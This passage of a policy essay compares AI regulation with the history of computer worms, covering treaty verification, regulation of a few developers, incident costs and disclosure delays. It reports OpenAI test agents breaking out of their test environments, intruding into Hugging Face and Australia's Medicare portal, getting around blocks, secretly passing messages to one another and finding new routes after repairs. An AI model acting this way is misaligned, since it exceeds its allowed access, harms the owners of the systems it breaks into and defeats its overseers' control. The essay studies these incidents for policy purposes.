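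Better training methods will make such a rule harder to enforce. Suppose they cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. The developer who needed 32,000 chips would need about 10,700 after one year and 3,600 after two. A treaty would have to keep lowering its limit, and inspectors would have to cover more and smaller sites.

Verification is much harder once training ends. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up about a terabyte at one byte each, which fits on a portable drive. An inspector looking for an illegal copy therefore has much the same problem as one looking for a stored worm. The copy is useless without chips to run it on, so a country could not easily hide thousands of agents working at once, but a few running copies would be hard to find.

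A limit on computing power may also miss the feature that makes a model dangerous. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the prototype behind most of the attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model that took part. OpenAI called the prototype more capable, but a rule based only on size would have treated the two much the same. It also would not have covered the test conditions, in which OpenAI had deliberately switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

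To verify a rule on loss of control, inspectors would need to know how developers test their models and what they do when something goes wrong. On 27 June an OpenAI monitoring tool detected suspicious activity in the company's research network. Staff traced it to agents in a hacking test and decided they didn't need to stop the test. A satellite could not have detected that decision, but an outside evaluator working inside the company might have learned of it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to allow evaluators this kind of access.

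Poor verification is a weaker objection to limits on training large models than it was to limits on worms, but it is about as strong an objection to limits on copied models. A cap on training would be the easiest rule for outsiders to check, but governments also have the most reason to resist it. A rule on loss of control would need inspectors with much closer access.

### A few companies instead of millions of owners

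Cleaning up Conficker depended on the owners of millions of computers, but only a few companies hold the leading AI models. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype involved in the Hugging Face attack without needing anyone else's cooperation.

Governments can also regulate these companies even though they are privately owned, and some already do. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models since August 2026, and Illinois has a law on audits of AI developers. The EU's rules exclude systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so they follow the familiar pattern of binding companies but not the state's own agencies.

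Australia decided to add its own rules after the Medicare intrusion. Under the plans described in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, every frontier AI company that wants to operate there would have to do the following:

- identify and manage serious risks from its models;
- allow independent evaluation of them;
- keep security controls in place throughout development and use;
- disclose incidents of rogue behaviour rapidly.

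A new regulator could impose large penalties. The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027, so parliament could still weaken or reject it.

Companies and researchers forced governments to rewrite the export controls on intrusion software, but AI companies have so far been more accommodating about reporting breaches. According to *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, a Reuters report in The Standard, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents. They acknowledged that they could currently choose whether to notify victims. Reporting is a light burden, however, so their support for it reveals little about how they would react to a limit on what they could build.

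Australia also has limited power over companies based elsewhere. It can keep a developer out of its market, which matters to OpenAI but may not matter to a foreign military contractor or somebody who releases a model for free. The agent broke into Medicare from a test inside an American company, not through a product on sale in Australia. A treaty could help because it would oblige the developer's own government to act.

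The old ownership problem partly remains on the victims' side. The Australian government owned the ageing Medicare portal, and its Home Affairs department has ordered a stocktake of weak systems across the government by March 2027. But companies, hospitals and individuals own many more weak systems, and no AI law can make all of them install security fixes, just as no treaty on worms could have.

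Private ownership is a weak explanation for the lack of a ban on releasing worms, and a weaker one for the lack of rules on frontier AI, because a government can regulate the few developers that matter far more easily than every network owner. If many people could run equally capable models at home, regulators would again face millions of users, but the developers would still be few enough to regulate before they released anything.

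### What the incidents cost

Both incidents did little known damage compared with NotPetya. At Hugging Face the agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company said it had found no tampering with its public models and datasets. It had to rebuild the affected machines and replace the stolen credentials, and it apologised to users for the disruption. When OpenAI (2026) first accepted responsibility, in a July statement it has since updated, it said its agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, with no sign of wider harm to those services.

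At Medicare the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. It could also read parts of the portal's program files, and it created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* in Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine. None of the parties reported that anyone had been hurt, and none gave a figure for the financial losses.

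Human hackers had caused far worse breaches in Australia. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists several, including the theft of personal and health data on about 9.7 million customers of the insurer Medibank in 2022 and about 12.9 million people from the prescription service MediSecure in 2024. The OpenAI agent is not known to have exposed any patient's data. Yet the government disclosed the intrusion on 24 September and on 10 November promised a regulator.

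The harm was too small to explain such a quick response. It probably mattered more that the intruder was an AI agent, that the target was a government website and that the company had been slow to disclose it. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent had found a way around blocks telling it "no". People find that alarming even when the stolen files are mundane.

The Australian plan is some evidence against the idea that governments regulate only after many deaths. It is weaker evidence about a treaty, because it binds companies and not governments. Governments also responded to worms with national measures, such as sanctions and security budgets, but did not agree to any international limit on states.

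Expected harm could matter more with AI than it did with worms. If AI incidents stay small, people may discount the warnings, as they may have discounted warnings of a "cyber 9/11". But an agent that can break into a well-defended company like Hugging Face while looking for test answers could presumably do much more damage if somebody told it to, or if its goal required it. Most hospitals would probably be less prepared than Hugging Face was.

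For now, the low-harm explanation applies to an AI treaty about as well as it did to one on worms, since there have been no known deaths or large losses. One visible disaster could change that, though a series of scattered failures might not.

### Nine days and twelve weeks

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its own agents' part in the July attack nine days after it began, but took twelve weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion. The table compares the two cases. Some accounts date the Medicare intrusion to 19 June because it happened early that day in Australian time.

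| Event | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11 to 13 July | 18 June |
| Victim learned of it | By 16 July, from its own monitoring | 11 September, from an email |
| OpenAI found its agents' involvement | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 24 September |

Hugging Face had prepared for attacks and used AI in its own defence. Its monitoring system, which uses language models to pick serious signals out of routine ones, raised the alarm. Its staff then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, and say this took hours instead of the usual days. They had first tried commercial models, but those models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

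Even so, the intruders had a weekend inside the company's systems, and OpenAI could have stopped them earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. After the alert of 27 June, a second one on 5 July led OpenAI to shut down an internal service that agents had compromised, cancel their credentials and add new controls. It restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were on the public internet again the next day.

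OpenAI had therefore contained the problem quickly, but the containment lasted less than three days. Staff had repaired particular weaknesses. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't yet realise that the agents were passing one another messages, or why it mattered. The models found another way by themselves, whereas worm authors, such as Conficker's, had to write a new version to get around a repair.

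The Medicare case was a more ordinary failure of slow communication. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages the government gave to parliament. OpenAI had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, after a review covering billions of test and training runs. It waited another four weeks before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff opened the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the intrusion nine days after the email arrived.

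OpenAI told the Australian government that it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, since a false report would have wasted the agency's time. But OpenAI had told Hugging Face within a day of finding the connection, when much was still uncertain. Albanese objected to the delay and the use of a public mailbox, and said investigators would also look at why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

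A quiet intrusion can go unnoticed for longer than a destructive worm because it doesn't disable computers. Services Australia might never have found out about one such intrusion if OpenAI had not gone back through its records. Quick containment depends on somebody noticing, so it is less likely for AI agents that copy files than for worms that wreck computers.

Defenders may also have less time to prepare. The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, warned in June 2026 that AI is shortening the time between when a flaw is discovered and when attackers exploit it. Assumptions about cyber risk can now go out of date in months instead of years, according to the *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), published by ASD, Australia's signals intelligence agency. Organisations that had two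 months to install the patch against WannaCry and failed to do so would presumably be even less prepared if they had only days.

The Australian response gives some support to the theory that fast containment reduces the demand for law. Albanese's main complaint was that OpenAI had been slow, and mandatory reporting was among the first measures he announced. If OpenAI had phoned promptly in June, the incident might have remained a technical matter between two security teams. But Australia is one case, and the victim there was a government that could write its own law, whereas Hugging Face could only publish an account and go to the police.

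Fast containment explains the lack of binding rules less well for AI than for worms, because AI developers and victims have not contained incidents reliably. Mandatory reporting could strengthen this explanation by bringing technical teams in sooner, which might ease some of the pressure for a treaty.

An AI system would be much harder to contain if it could copy itself onto other people's computers and keep running there. In both incidents the models ran on OpenAI's systems, so the company could switch them off once it knew what they were doing. Nobody can switch off a worm that way, and the same would be true of a capable model running on thousands of machines whose owners don't know it is there.
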